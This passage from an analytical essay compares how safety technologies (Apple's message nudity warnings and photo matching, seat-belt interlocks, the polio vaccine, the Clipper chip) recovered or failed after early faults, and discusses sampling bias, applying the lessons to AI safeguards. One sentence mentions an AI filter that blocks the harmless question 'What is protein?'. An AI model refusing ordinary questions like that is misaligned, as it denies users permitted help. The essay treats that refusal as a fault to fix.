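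Apple announced another feature on the same day and kept it. Software on a child's phone checks pictures sent through Messages, blurs any that seem to contain nudity, and offers advice. It classifies new pictures rather than matching known ones, so it probably makes more mistakes than the abandoned system would have. But a mistake only blurs a harmless picture, which the child can still choose to see.

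Apple originally planned to pair its nudity warnings with notifications to the parents of children under 13 who looked at or sent a nude picture. Critics objected that this could endanger children with abusive parents or reveal that a child was gay. Apple removed the notifications and released the warnings that December. In 2023 it turned them on by default for younger children and offered adults an optional version. Many people had confused the warnings with photo matching back in August, when Apple announced both, and Apple admitted that announcing them together was partly to blame. But the anger at photo matching did not end the nudity warnings, which recovered because Apple could remove the part people objected to and still have a useful feature.

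### Errors and purposes

| Case | Visible benefit | Could engineers fix the fault? | Could people refuse? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Low, except in a crash | Partly | Not legally, but many disconnected it | Being forced |
| Polio vaccine | High within two years | Yes | Yes | A deadly error |
| Clipper | Low for users | Yes, but this would not have satisfied critics | Officially yes | Its purpose |
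| Apple's photo matching | Low for users | Largely | Yes, by not using iCloud Photos | What it might be used for |

Whether people can refuse a safety technology only partly explains whether they come to accept it. The Clipper chip and Apple's photo matching were both optional and failed, while mandatory seat belt laws succeeded. People may doubt that an optional technology will stay optional, as many did with Clipper. Being able to opt out also doesn't help people who object to the whole system, not just to their own part in it.

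The kind of objection people raised fits the outcomes better. Parents wanted a polio vaccine but objected to one that gave children polio, so a safe vaccine fully resolved their complaint. Clipper's critics did not want an improved version of the chip. The seat-belt interlock falls between these cases, since many drivers accepted that belts saved lives but did not want to be forced to wear them, and the version that returned can be switched off. Among AI safeguards, a filter that blocks the question "What is protein?" resembles the vaccine, because nearly everyone agrees that the filter should allow that question.

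Visible benefit explains the outcomes equally well, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations or to rule out chance. Suppose each of four technologies had four yes-or-no features set by coin toss. A given feature would match the outcomes perfectly, either present in every success and absent from every failure or the reverse, one time in eight. At least one of the four features would do so about 41% of the time.

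### The cases people remember

These cases are also a biased sample, because people write about technologies that caused a scandal. Suppose 20 safeguards had a bad first use and 10 of them recovered. If historians write about nine that did not recover but only three that did, anyone relying on their books will think that a quarter recover, when half do.

Safety technologies that people accept quietly are easy to overlook, even when their effects are large. Mashaw and Harfst cite electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, as a technology that NHTSA required only when carmakers were already installing it. Drivers didn't revolt against it, so researchers had no backlash to study. Most drivers have also accepted the long seat belt warnings in today's cars without argument, though these resemble the buzzers that Congress restricted in 1974. A lack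 of protest can also mean that people don't know a technology exists, as with the tracking dots on printed pages.

Some failures are also forgotten. In the late 1980s, many American cars had motorised shoulder belts that slid into place along the door frame. They were cumbersome and unreliable, and people who forgot to fasten the separate lap belt could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Carmakers replaced the motorised belts with air bags within a few years. They were on the road for longer than the interlock but are much less famous, probably because getting rid of them didn't require a fight in Congress.

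A fairer test would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. NHTSA's first set of car-safety regulations, for example, had 19 entries. A researcher could record how the public received each one, whether it had serious faults at the start, and what had become of it 20 years later. The same method would work for AI if someone listed every safeguard the large companies introduced in a given year, including those no user complained about.
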